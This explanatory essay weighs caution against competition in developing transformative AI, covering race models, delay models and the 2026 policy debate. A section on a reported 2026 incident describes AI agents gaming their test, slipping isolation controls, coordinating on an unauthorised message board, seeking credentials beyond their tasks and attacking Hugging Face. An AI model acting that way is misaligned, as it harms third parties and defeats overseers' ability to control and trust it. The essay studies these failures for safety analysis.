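# Caution or Competition in the Development of Transformative AI

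## What are the caution frame and the competition frame?

The caution frame and the competition frame are two ways of thinking about how governments, companies and individuals should act before transformative artificial intelligence arrives, meaning AI that could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who take the caution frame care most about how this AI is developed, and above all want to avoid haste. Those who take the competition frame care most about which country or company leads when it arrives. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), drew the distinction in 2021 in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes.

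The disagreement has since reached the White House. Within a single day in September 2026, the heads of the four biggest American AI companies endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. President Donald Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy" against AI, as quoted in Mint.

### Transformative AI, alignment and strategic advantage

The term transformative AI is older than the two frames. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought a system would probably qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that causes the transition. The same was true of a system that could do, unaided and at a cost similar to that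 of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages. He also counted technologies that are themselves AI, such as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

This definition is based on AI's effects, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by capability, as AI at least as capable as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. A system that could form hypotheses and design experiments, but was clumsy at everything else, would not be AGI but might still be transformative. The definition is vague, however. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares the definitions in use, calls it "far from obvious" what change on the scale of the industrial revolution would amount to. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser concedes that most people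 misunderstand the definition at first. This vagueness is a limited problem for choosing between the frames, because people on both sides accept that something very large may happen quickly and that the decisions of a few people may shape it.

The speed matters a good deal to the argument. Karnofsky is thinking mainly of AI that automates scientific and technological research, which he calls PASTA (process for automating scientific and technological advancement). In a later essay, Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, he explains why it could set off an explosion of progress. For most of history, more resources supported more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas produced more resources. That loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when societies began to use their wealth to make people richer instead of to support a larger population. AI that has ideas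 would restore the loop, because resources could then be used to build more AI. Karnofsky thinks hundreds of years' worth of progress might fit into a few months.

One danger is that AI systems may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend and may be unable to correct. Alignment is the technical work of making AI systems pursue the intended aims. Developers train modern AI by trial and error, rewarding the behaviour they want. When they are wrong about a question, they reward the wrong answer and so unintentionally train the system to deceive. Such a system could end up steering towards a state of the world that nobody chose, as a chess program steers towards checkmate. According to Karnofsky, disaster requires both misaligned aims and the power to defeat humanity, by which he means taking control of the world and keeping people from interfering. Systems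 no more capable than people might gain that power by working throughout the economy and copying themselves until they outnumbered humans or commanded more resources.

The other danger comes from whoever controls such systems. If research runs at hundreds of times its usual speed, a small lead in time becomes a huge lead in technology. For example, if AI packed two hundred years of progress into four months, a country three months ahead would have technology about 150 years beyond its rival's. A technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others is called a decisive strategic advantage. Karnofsky compares this to the way a few smallish European states took over much of the rest of the world. The arithmetic assumes that the rival cannot steal or copy the leader's work and that factories can build inventions about as fast as AI designs them, and neither assumption is certain.

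### From misaligned AI to a long reflection

Karnofsky's case for caution depends on a ranking of the ways the world might go through this transition, and on the idea of digital people, which are computer simulations of persons. Digital people need not age or die, and whoever runs their virtual environment could reset it whenever an unwanted leader or religion gained ground. A political order maintained this way might last indefinitely, an outcome known as lock-in.

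In the 2021 essay, the worst transition ends with misaligned AI in charge, because humans and everything they value could then disappear. The next worst is what Karnofsky calls adversarial technological maturity, in which the technology works and obeys its owners, but several countries or coalitions hold it and fear one another. AI systems and digital people can copy themselves without limit, so the party that expands fastest gains the most influence, and careful parties may soon be outnumbered. A coalition that suspects another of planning permanent rule has a reason to attack first. The struggle could end in war, or with a single person and his copies controlling much of the galaxy.

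Negotiation and governance would be better. Countries might agree in advance that each country, or each individual, may create a certain number of digital people, under human rights protections and within a limited region of space. The best outcome would be a period of reflection, an idea Karnofsky takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which the world coordinates well enough to put off every irreversible step while people work out together what they want. Karnofsky says he does not know whether such a process could reach a fair result.

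A footnote in the essay contains an important exception to this order. Adversarial technological maturity could be worse than misaligned AI if power went to people who deliberately inflict suffering. Someone who thinks a cruel regime is the likely winner can therefore accept Karnofsky's reasoning and still put competition first. The ranking also orders outcomes by how bad they are and leaves out how probable they are, and a remote chance of the worst outcome may deserve less effort than a large chance of the second worst. Karnofsky recognizes this and treats the difficulty of alignment as a major open question. An informal survey on that question, sent to about 117 specialists, drew answers across almost the whole range.

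### Who makes the key decisions

The competition frame centers on which country or company develops transformative AI first, which has no bearing on the ranking. If a technology like PASTA appears first in one country, that country's government will make many of the crucial decisions about whether and how to regulate the explosion of inventions that follows, and the people who run the leading projects will have unusual influence over it. So it could matter enormously whether the government is authoritarian, whether it understands the risks, and whether it would use the technology to entrench one group in power. Karnofsky asks which governments are least likely to entrench one group and says he doesn't feel great about any of them.

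Karnofsky distinguishes the competition frame from adversarial technological maturity, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve rivals trying to outpace each other. The competition frame is a strategy for the years before the advanced technology exists, while adversarial technological maturity is a condition of the world afterward. A coalition that developed advanced AI long before anyone else might prevent that condition through a series of good decisions, but a coalition that competed badly could make it more likely.

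The distinction applies to companies as well as states. American debate usually treats China as the rival, but a laboratory in San Francisco may also fear that the wrong people, those at the laboratory across town, will be in charge at the decisive moment. In his later essay, Karnofsky reports having seen companies A and B each justify its haste by the need to beat the other. He finds a preference about who leads easier to defend for states. He writes that it is arguably clear that non-authoritarian countries would be better leaders than authoritarian ones, whereas outsiders mostly cannot tell from a person's conduct today what that person would do with enormous power.

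### One action, two verdicts

If a country is less authoritarian than its rivals, someone in the competition frame may think that funding a domestic AI laboratory is the most useful thing its government can do, because it makes a tolerable government more likely to make the crucial decisions. Someone in the caution frame thinks the funding leaves less time for alignment research and provokes everybody else. Karnofsky doubts that such funding would reliably help even the country that provides it. An American national project might cause other governments to start their own, and some of them could mobilise huge public funds more quickly than the US government. The United States might therefore have better odds if most AI research stayed in private companies.

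The two frames also favor opposite foreign policies. Karnofsky suggests that cautious people might push back against hawkish moves between the great powers, or set up AI versions of Pugwash, an international conference that aims to reduce the risk of military conflict. Hostility erodes the trust that agreements to go slowly require. Someone in the competition frame would reply that easing the pressure gives an authoritarian rival time to catch up, and that the rival may offer nothing in return. The frames also conflict over smaller decisions, such as whether to discourage investors from funding AI research. Doing so gains time if it slows every developer, but if only some developers heed the appeal, the others may take the lead.

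Even so, the frames are not opposites, and Karnofsky calls the division a simplification. Someone mainly worried about misaligned AI may want to move fast now so that one country gains a large enough lead to go slowly later. Karnofsky developed this idea in a 2022 essay that compares AI development to a minefield. Someone who wants a particular country to win also has a reason to care about alignment, since that country would gain nothing by building AI it cannot control. Karnofsky puts "serious weight on both frames" and is unsure which is more helpful, or whether either is.

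A current example of the mixture comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks cooperation with China on safety. He also describes a tension in Anthropic's strategy of showing that responsible practices are possible and getting competitors to copy them. A leading company has more influence of this kind, but its lead also accelerates the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who strongly favors caution, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the harms of this strategy outweigh its benefits.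 He argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, that the safety practices it spreads are still woefully inadequate, and that, by Amodei's own admission, a company can set an example from second place.

### Is competition overrated by default?

Karnofsky weighs both frames but fears that most people will drift towards competition for bad reasons. He thinks people are more motivated by helping good people beat bad people than by helping everyone avoid an impersonal accident, and that they are too confident about who the good people are. Speeding up a favoured country or company is also lucrative and exciting, while restraint seldom is. People easily fear falling behind a frightening rival, but misaligned AI sounds to them like science fiction.

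Karnofsky's *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, on Cold Takes, also describes how warnings about AI can backfire. Someone who wants a friend to worry about AI has to convince him first that it could be tremendously powerful, and then that building it carelessly could ruin everyone, including the builders. The first point is easier to understand, so the friend grasps only that one and sets out to help people he likes build powerful AI as fast as possible. Karnofsky says he has seen this happen in several significant cases, which he declines to name. He worries most about national security officials, who in his experience respond to a dangerous technology by wanting their own country to have it first.

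These reasons are observations about psychology with no measurement behind them, and outsiders cannot check the unnamed instances. They also do not settle the main issue. People's enjoyment of a contest between good and bad sides does not show that the sides are equally good, and a rival can be both frightening and dangerous. Karnofsky's fear has held up fairly well, though, as a prediction about people in high office. In the remark that Mint reports, Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins." Beijing responded by warning that "confrontation and vicious competition" would make AI hard to govern. The warning uses the language of caution, which one would also expect from the country that is trying to catch up.

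It has done worse as a prediction about everybody else. By November 2026, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, growing public concern and sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made American safety legislation more likely. One of Karnofsky's reasons has also become weaker, because misaligned AI is now less abstract. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, one of which is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack such targets, and the attacks had nothing to do with their task. Such events give people something definite to fear, but so far they have not produced much law. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) counted no new statutes and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

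The caution frame also has attractions, which Karnofsky's list leaves out. It lets people feel above national rivalry. The harm from delay is hard to see, since patients who die before a cure arrives do not know that a slower pace delayed it. Researchers who study AI risk depend for their funding on the belief that the risk is serious. The science-fiction point applies to both frames, since films have taught audiences to expect machines that turn on their makers, and Karnofsky wonders whether that theme is too common. These points are as speculative as his, but someone who discounts the competition frame because of the attractions he lists ought to discount the caution frame somewhat because of these.

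### Do calls for caution serve the companies that make them?

A more specific suspicion concerns money. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that ought to restrain it. As VandeHei and Allen relay his argument, large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but the many small firms that adapt models for particular businesses cannot. A columnist develops the charge in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), pointing out that Amodei asks for audits in his September essay but does not mention product liability, which grows with what a product does and would therefore cost Anthropic more. He adds that the American airline regulator, under the industry's influence, approved no new major carrier in forty years.

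Companies could also profit from a slowdown in other ways. According to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026), Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have pointed out that the leading companies could preserve their lead by brokering one. Companies would also save the enormous cost of training new models while they kept selling the old ones, as *US AI companies call for a slower pace, but their motives are complicated* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean report that draws on the Wall Street Journal, notes. Mint cites analysts at the data firm PitchBook who speak of "tactical market strategies", and adds that dramatic hints of power help to support high valuations. The timing encouraged such interpretations, since Anthropic called for restraint in September while it was preparing to sell its shares to the public, and two months later it completed the largest such offering in history.

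Some critics who are not Trump's allies share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he remarks that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the share sale. He also criticises the proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares this to bank supervision, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Both critics accept much of the caution frame but do not trust the industry to apply it to itself.

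The charge does not show that the warnings are false, because a company can profit from a true warning. The investor Gavin Baker, whom Olson quotes, thinks that Amodei is surely sincere and that the proposals are also good for Amodei's business. The argument from fixed costs depends on which companies the rules would cover. Amodei addresses his proposals to frontier companies, which build the most capable models. Rules limited to those companies would spare the small firms in Sacks's example, though they would still burden a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. There are commercial interests on both sides. The heads of Nvidia and Microsoft favour open-weight models, which customers can download and adapt, and Nvidia sells more chips when more firms train models. A laboratory that urges its government to outcompete China may gain contracts and lighter rules.

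In the essay on issues beyond misalignment, Karnofsky proposes a test that doesn't require knowing people's motives. He would place more trust in people and companies willing to hurt their own chances of leading in order to reduce everyone's risk. He likens this to the judgement of Solomon, in which the true mother gives up the child to save its life. Karnofsky has a personal connection to the company now most in question, since in 2016 he named Amodei among the close friends who advised him on AI, but anyone can apply the test.

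In September 2026 the companies did poorly on it. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* points out that none of those that backed the slowdown had named a model that would arrive later as a result. Vance called their request "a bit of a Trojan horse". By the end of November Anthropic had delayed a release and put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that very substantial in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, it gave up half of it. But The Business Times reports that the company's shares rose more than 10 per cent on the day of the announcement, recovering from a slide the week before, so investors cannot have thought the delay ruinous. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz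 is less generous, saying that it sometimes does the right thing when that puts it at a disadvantage and sometimes does not.

VandeHei and Allen relay a report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Commercial advantage is an unlikely explanation for wanting to stop, because a company that stopped training would soon lose customers to one that continued, which would hurt its employees too.

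## Which facts decide between the two frames?

Either slowing down or racing could be a mistake, even if everyone who urges it is sincere. The choice depends on how likely AI is to escape human control, how likely a rival is to lead if AI stays under control, and how bad the rival's leadership would be. The small model below combines these three quantities, using invented numbers for illustration. It does not come from a published source.

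Let m be the chance of a misalignment catastrophe, and let r be the chance that the rival leads if there is no catastrophe. Let v be the value of a future led by the rival, on a scale where 0 is catastrophe and 1 is the good outcome, in which the AI works as intended and the rival does not lead. If v is 0.9, the rival's victory would cost a tenth of what is at stake. A strategy is then worth

(1 − m) × [1 − r(1 − v)]

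The first factor is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The second is the average value of the future once that danger has passed.

Suppose that r is 0.1 and m is 0.2 when racing, and that r is 0.4 and m is 0.1 when cautious. Racing is then worth 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1v), or 0.72 + 0.08v, and caution is worth 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4v), or 0.54 + 0.36v. Caution is worth more if v is greater than about 0.64, so someone should race only if they think the rival's victory would forfeit more than about a third of the future's value. The table changes m and keeps everything else the same.

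| m when racing | m when cautious | Which strategy is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | Caution, if v is above about 0.64 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | Caution, if v is above about 0.97 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | Caution, for every v from 0 to 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | Racing, for every v below 1 |

Caution halves the risk in the first three rows, but the benefit depends on the starting risk. Halving a 2 per cent risk saves one percentage point, which is too little to justify a thirty-point rise in the rival's chances unless the rival would run the world almost as well. Halving a 60 per cent risk raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 40 to 70 per cent, which justifies the rise in the rival's chances even if the rival's victory is as bad as catastrophe.

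In the last row, the risk from racing is just as high, but racing is the better choice. A high risk of catastrophe therefore does not by itself favour caution. The choice depends on how much caution lowers that risk. With these values of r, caution is the better choice for every v if it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than half.

So a pessimist about alignment can favour racing without contradiction. Someone who thinks disaster is 60 per cent likely whatever anyone does can still influence who leads in the other 40 per cent of cases. Caution might leave m unchanged because a rival may build the dangerous system anyway. It might also do so if alignment research depends on having frontier systems to study, since slowing AI development would then slow alignment research too, and the delay would gain little. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports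 this second argument, though the paper itself opposes racing.

The increase in r from caution matters as much as the benefit. If caution raised r only from 0.1 to 0.15, caution would be the better choice in the first row for every v, and the two sides would not need to agree on how bad the rival is.

### Published models of a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this kind in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, competing developers choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's level of safety is the chance that everyone avoids disaster. Enmity measures how bad it is for a developer when a rival wins. An enmity of 0.4 means that a rival's win is 40 per cent as bad as disaster. Enmity is therefore 1 − v, and a developer's expected payoff has the same form as the formula above. In the 2016 model,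 however, developers also respond to one another, and each has a reason to cut safety when the others do.

In a more recent version, two states can either race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, or pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint without peer review, assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. With those risks and the same values of r, caution wins in the illustration if v is above about 0.52. Both assumptions are open to doubt, because the 15 per cent is a judgement based on surveys of researchers and a pause that removes all risk is the most favourable case for caution.

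Roussel and colleagues find that both states race when they are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe. If a catastrophe would be harmful enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. Between these extremes, both may prefer a joint pause but fear being the only one to keep it, or the leading state may pause while the one behind races to overtake it. A pause is easier to sustain when the prize for winning is smaller or when it is more uncertain whether anyone can build superintelligence.

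v also depends on more than the rival's character. On their scale, a safe victory is worth 1, and the loss from catastrophe can be any size. If defeat is worth 0 and catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, defeat lies halfway between the two, and v is 0.5. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, v is 0.9. Someone who detests the rival may still give v a high value, because extinction would be so much worse than defeat.

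The largest gains from caution appear in a model of competing companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories as they progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75 per cent of the time. If a common rule governs how much of their computing power they use to make models more capable, it takes 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1 per cent. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without slowing the race, lowers the risk only to 53.6 per cent.

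If the illustration used Gan's two risks, caution would win even if v were 0 and the rival's chance of leading rose from 10 to 75 per cent. But Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says his numbers describe a scenario and do not estimate the real risk. The 4.1 per cent also applies only when the rule binds every laboratory, so that none loses its place. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less. Joint caution can therefore lower m a great deal and leave r almost unchanged, whereas caution by one side may lower m only a little and raise r a lot. In arguments about "slowing down", one person often means joint caution and another means caution by one side.

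This difference can reverse the effect of v. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats defeat by a rival state as equal to catastrophe, which means v is 0. It concedes that this is unrealistic, because states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and suggests that dropping the assumption could make racing more tempting when the risk of catastrophe is low. In the illustration, a higher v favours caution because caution is the strategy that risks defeat. But a state that breaks an agreement in order to race takes on a risk of defeat it would otherwise have avoided, so a milder defeat makes racing more attractive.

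The models differ most on whether greater danger deters deployment. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it does not. If one side waits, its rival deploys, so everyone faces the same risk of ruin either way. That risk cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the prize for being first. Tan finds that a worse catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss. This corresponds to the last row of the table, in which caution does not change m.

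Tan contrasts this result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the research organisation RAND, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. He attributes the difference to timing, because their players choose before the race begins, while his are already racing a rival who will accelerate whatever they do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also reaches a different result from Tan's. Its two firms lose all future profit in a disaster, and a firm that pauses can benefit from its rival's wish to avoid one. Under these assumptions, a higher hazard and faster safety progress both favour pacing, although fast safety progress does not rule out a race.

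Tan's argument is valid for a country whose rival will soon deploy an equally dangerous system whatever that country does. It is much weaker if the rival is far behind or would slow down too, because waiting would then lower the danger. Neither result can show that racing is rational in general, because each assumes how the rival will behave.

### Published models of delay

Other models leave out the rival and calculate how long to wait for AI to become safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 years by keeping death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

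This figure is little help in deciding whether to race, because hardly anyone faces a choice between now and never. It also counts only people alive today and assumes that 1,400 years of life are 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom's timing model is more useful. Waiting makes AI safer, but people die while we wait, so the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would no longer save more expected life than would be lost during that year. If safety work reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch under the simplest version of his formula is once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. That takes about eight months from a starting risk of 20 per cent, and a little over nine years from 50 per cent.

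In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) uses similar reasoning but counts the survival of humanity instead of the lives of individuals. He assumes that other dangers, such as nuclear war, have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction each year and that AI could end these dangers. With the same 10 per cent annual progress in safety, he recommends launching at a risk of about 1 per cent. The gap between 1 and 19 per cent comes almost entirely from counting humanity's extinction rather than individual deaths. An average person in Bostrom's model has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, 25 times humanity's annual chance of extinction in Binder's.

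In Binder's model, a threatened government may also have reason to hurry. It cares about its own survival, so it will use a higher figure for background danger than humanity as a whole would. If it put that danger at 1 per cent a year, the same rule would lead it to accept a risk from AI of about 9 per cent. Binder points out that sharing a safety technique could therefore increase the total danger, because the technique might make AI safe enough for a selfish government to launch but not safe enough for launching to be in humanity's interest.

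Attitudes to risk can matter even more than the choice of whose lives to count. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs faster economic growth against the chance that misaligned AI causes immediate extinction. With a fairly standard degree of risk aversion, the planner accepts a chance of no more than about 0.0028 per cent. A less risk-averse planner, for whom extra wealth keeps adding substantially to welfare, accepts a far higher risk. No forecast about AI could reconcile the 0.0028 per cent limit with Bostrom's 97 per cent, because the two calculations differ in which outcomes are valued and how.

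Delay has drawbacks even without a rival. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk to humanity only if the risk from AI is high compared with the combined other risks that advanced AI could help prevent. Gan shows that delay can even raise the risk from AI itself. Some danger comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties, and some comes from each month that an existing model is in use. If all the danger were of the second kind and stayed constant at every level of capability, a slower transition would only prolong exposure to it.

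The benefit of waiting also depends on when one waits. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then test the actual system and use it to help with the research. A pause at that stage would therefore lower m more per month than a pause today. In his models, the best strategy is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. But Bostrom does not analyze who benefits from leading, and he warns that a pause could move the work to less cooperative states.

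### What the illustration leaves out

The illustration assumes that the risk of catastrophe is the same whoever leads, but a careless rival can cause a catastrophe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. Suppose the rival's AI would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if the rival led, whatever the other side did. In the first row of the table, caution would then be the better choice only if v were above about 0.86. If the rival's risk were 50 per cent, racing would be the better choice for every v. Fear of misaligned AI can therefore be a reason to compete, provided one's own side really is more careful.

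The rival may also react to racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now but think that American racing could provoke it to start. If racing therefore left the rival with a 30 per cent chance of leading instead of 10 per cent, caution would be the better choice in the first row whenever v was above about 0.17. A hurried rival might also take less care, which would raise m.

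Some outcomes may be worse than extinction, an exception Karnofsky makes in a footnote about rulers who deliberately inflict suffering, so v can be negative. Even in the third row, where caution halves a 60 per cent risk, racing is the better choice if v is below −0.25. Smaller falls in v can also matter, and because v is an average, a small chance of a terrible regime can lower it a lot. If a rival's victory had a 90 per cent chance of being worth 0.8 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −5, v would be only 0.22.

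The same doubt applies to a victory by one's own side, which the illustration always values at 1. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. The choice between racing and caution depends on how much better one's own leadership would be than the rival's. If the rival's victory is worth 0.6, racing is the better choice in the first row when one's own victory is worth 1, but caution is better when it is worth only 0.8.

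## How hard is alignment, and does haste make it harder?

No single figure for the difficulty of alignment could decide between racing and caution, because a high risk favours caution only if caution can lower it. How likely AI is to escape human control is therefore one question, and how much that likelihood falls when developers have more time is another. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, draws the same lesson from Bostrom's models of delay. Even if superintelligence would at first be 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, the case for waiting depends roughly on how fast that figure falls. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself.)

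The evidence from 2026 is mostly about how likely misalignment is. Hardly any of it measures how more time would change that likelihood, so people debate that question mainly with theoretical models.

### What specialists expected

In 2021, Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 specialists, which is now mainly of historical interest. According to Cold Takes, one question asked about the existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's whole future, from "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". The other asked about the risk from AI systems that do not do what the people deploying them intended. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5 per cent, some put it above 95 per cent, and others gave just about every figure in between. Karnofsky thought this fairly reflected a field with practically no consensus.

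Respondents gave similar answers to both questions, which suggests they thought enough research would remove most of the danger. Otherwise, they should have rated the risk from misaligned systems well above the risk from too little research. But the survey did not ask how much research would be enough, or whether another year would be long enough to do it. The respondents had also chosen to work on AI risk, so they probably worried about it more than other researchers did. Almost any figure would fall within the range of answers, including the 15 per cent that Roussel and colleagues assume.

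Specialists have good reason to disagree about how hard alignment is. *Against racing to AGI* points out that nobody can have decisive evidence about aligning highly capable systems before they exist. Researchers also expect most current alignment techniques to stop working beyond some level of capability. Any conclusion from today's models about far more capable ones is therefore a long extrapolation.

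### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's. A research model OpenAI had built for internal use did most of this. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

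About 1,200 agents, which are copies of a model working on separate tasks, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. Roughly 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an AI research institute. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

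The agents attacked Hugging Face to try to pass their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. The agents looked for solutions elsewhere. Most of them had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they assumed in their reasoning that the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

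Developers call this reward hacking, meaning that an AI system earns its reward in a way they did not intend. OpenAI names three other patterns that contributed: persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents' adoption of one another's goals. It also found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files, became more frequent during one of the training runs used to produce the research model, and that training then reinforced it. This is what one would expect from Karnofsky's account of training by trial and error.

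Some of the agents recognised the problem in their written reasoning. One noted that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" but still prioritised finding the solution. Another paused over the harm to real infrastructure, and then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents drifted from their own tasks to seek access and credentials that might be useful to the group. People who fear an AI takeover have long predicted such behaviour, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal.

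Even so, the incident is much better evidence of misaligned behaviour than of an approaching takeover. The agents were pursuing a test score, they often got in one another's way, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for a test that rewarded breaking into software. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, though a sceptic could call it a containment failure that better isolation will fix.

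For far more capable systems, the models' tendency to cheat matters more than the damage done in this incident, because a much stronger system with the same tendency could do much more harm. OpenAI observes that its models' cheating has grown more complex as the models have become more capable, so capability alone has not stopped it. Developers now know about the tendency and can train against it, but the incident cannot show whether that will work. Investigators could reconstruct the attack largely because the agents wrote out their reasoning in readable text, which future systems may not do.

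The independent check was narrow. Redwood says that almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July and that its agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. The agreement did not cover what happened in training since May, so the explanation of how the behaviour arose relies on OpenAI's own account.

The incident also provides some evidence about the effects of haste, though less than it may seem to. An agent left its first note for other agents on 12 May, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know how much the agents were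 communicating, and OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July. With more time, someone might have put these warnings together, but that is a guess, because an organisation in no hurry can also fail to pass on a warning.

In September 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This counts against the hope that the lessons of July would quickly solve the problem. It also shows that OpenAI's tests caught a fault before release and that the company acted on the result, which it had failed to do in June.

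### Automated alignment research

The most encouraging evidence of the year is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from Anthropic's fellowship programme, published in August. They had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 do the work of alignment researchers on ten common failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on public benchmarks, and the agent used the score to plan its next attempt.

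Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents found methods that reduced all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. The improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours. On all seven failures for which people made proposals, the best automated method beat the best human one, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Anthropic gives the example of deception, where the best automated methods closed 85 per cent of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20 per cent. Against the best human proposal, Anthropic puts Claude's advantage at only 20 per cent. The human researchers also could not test and revise their ideas,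 whereas the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it somewhat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

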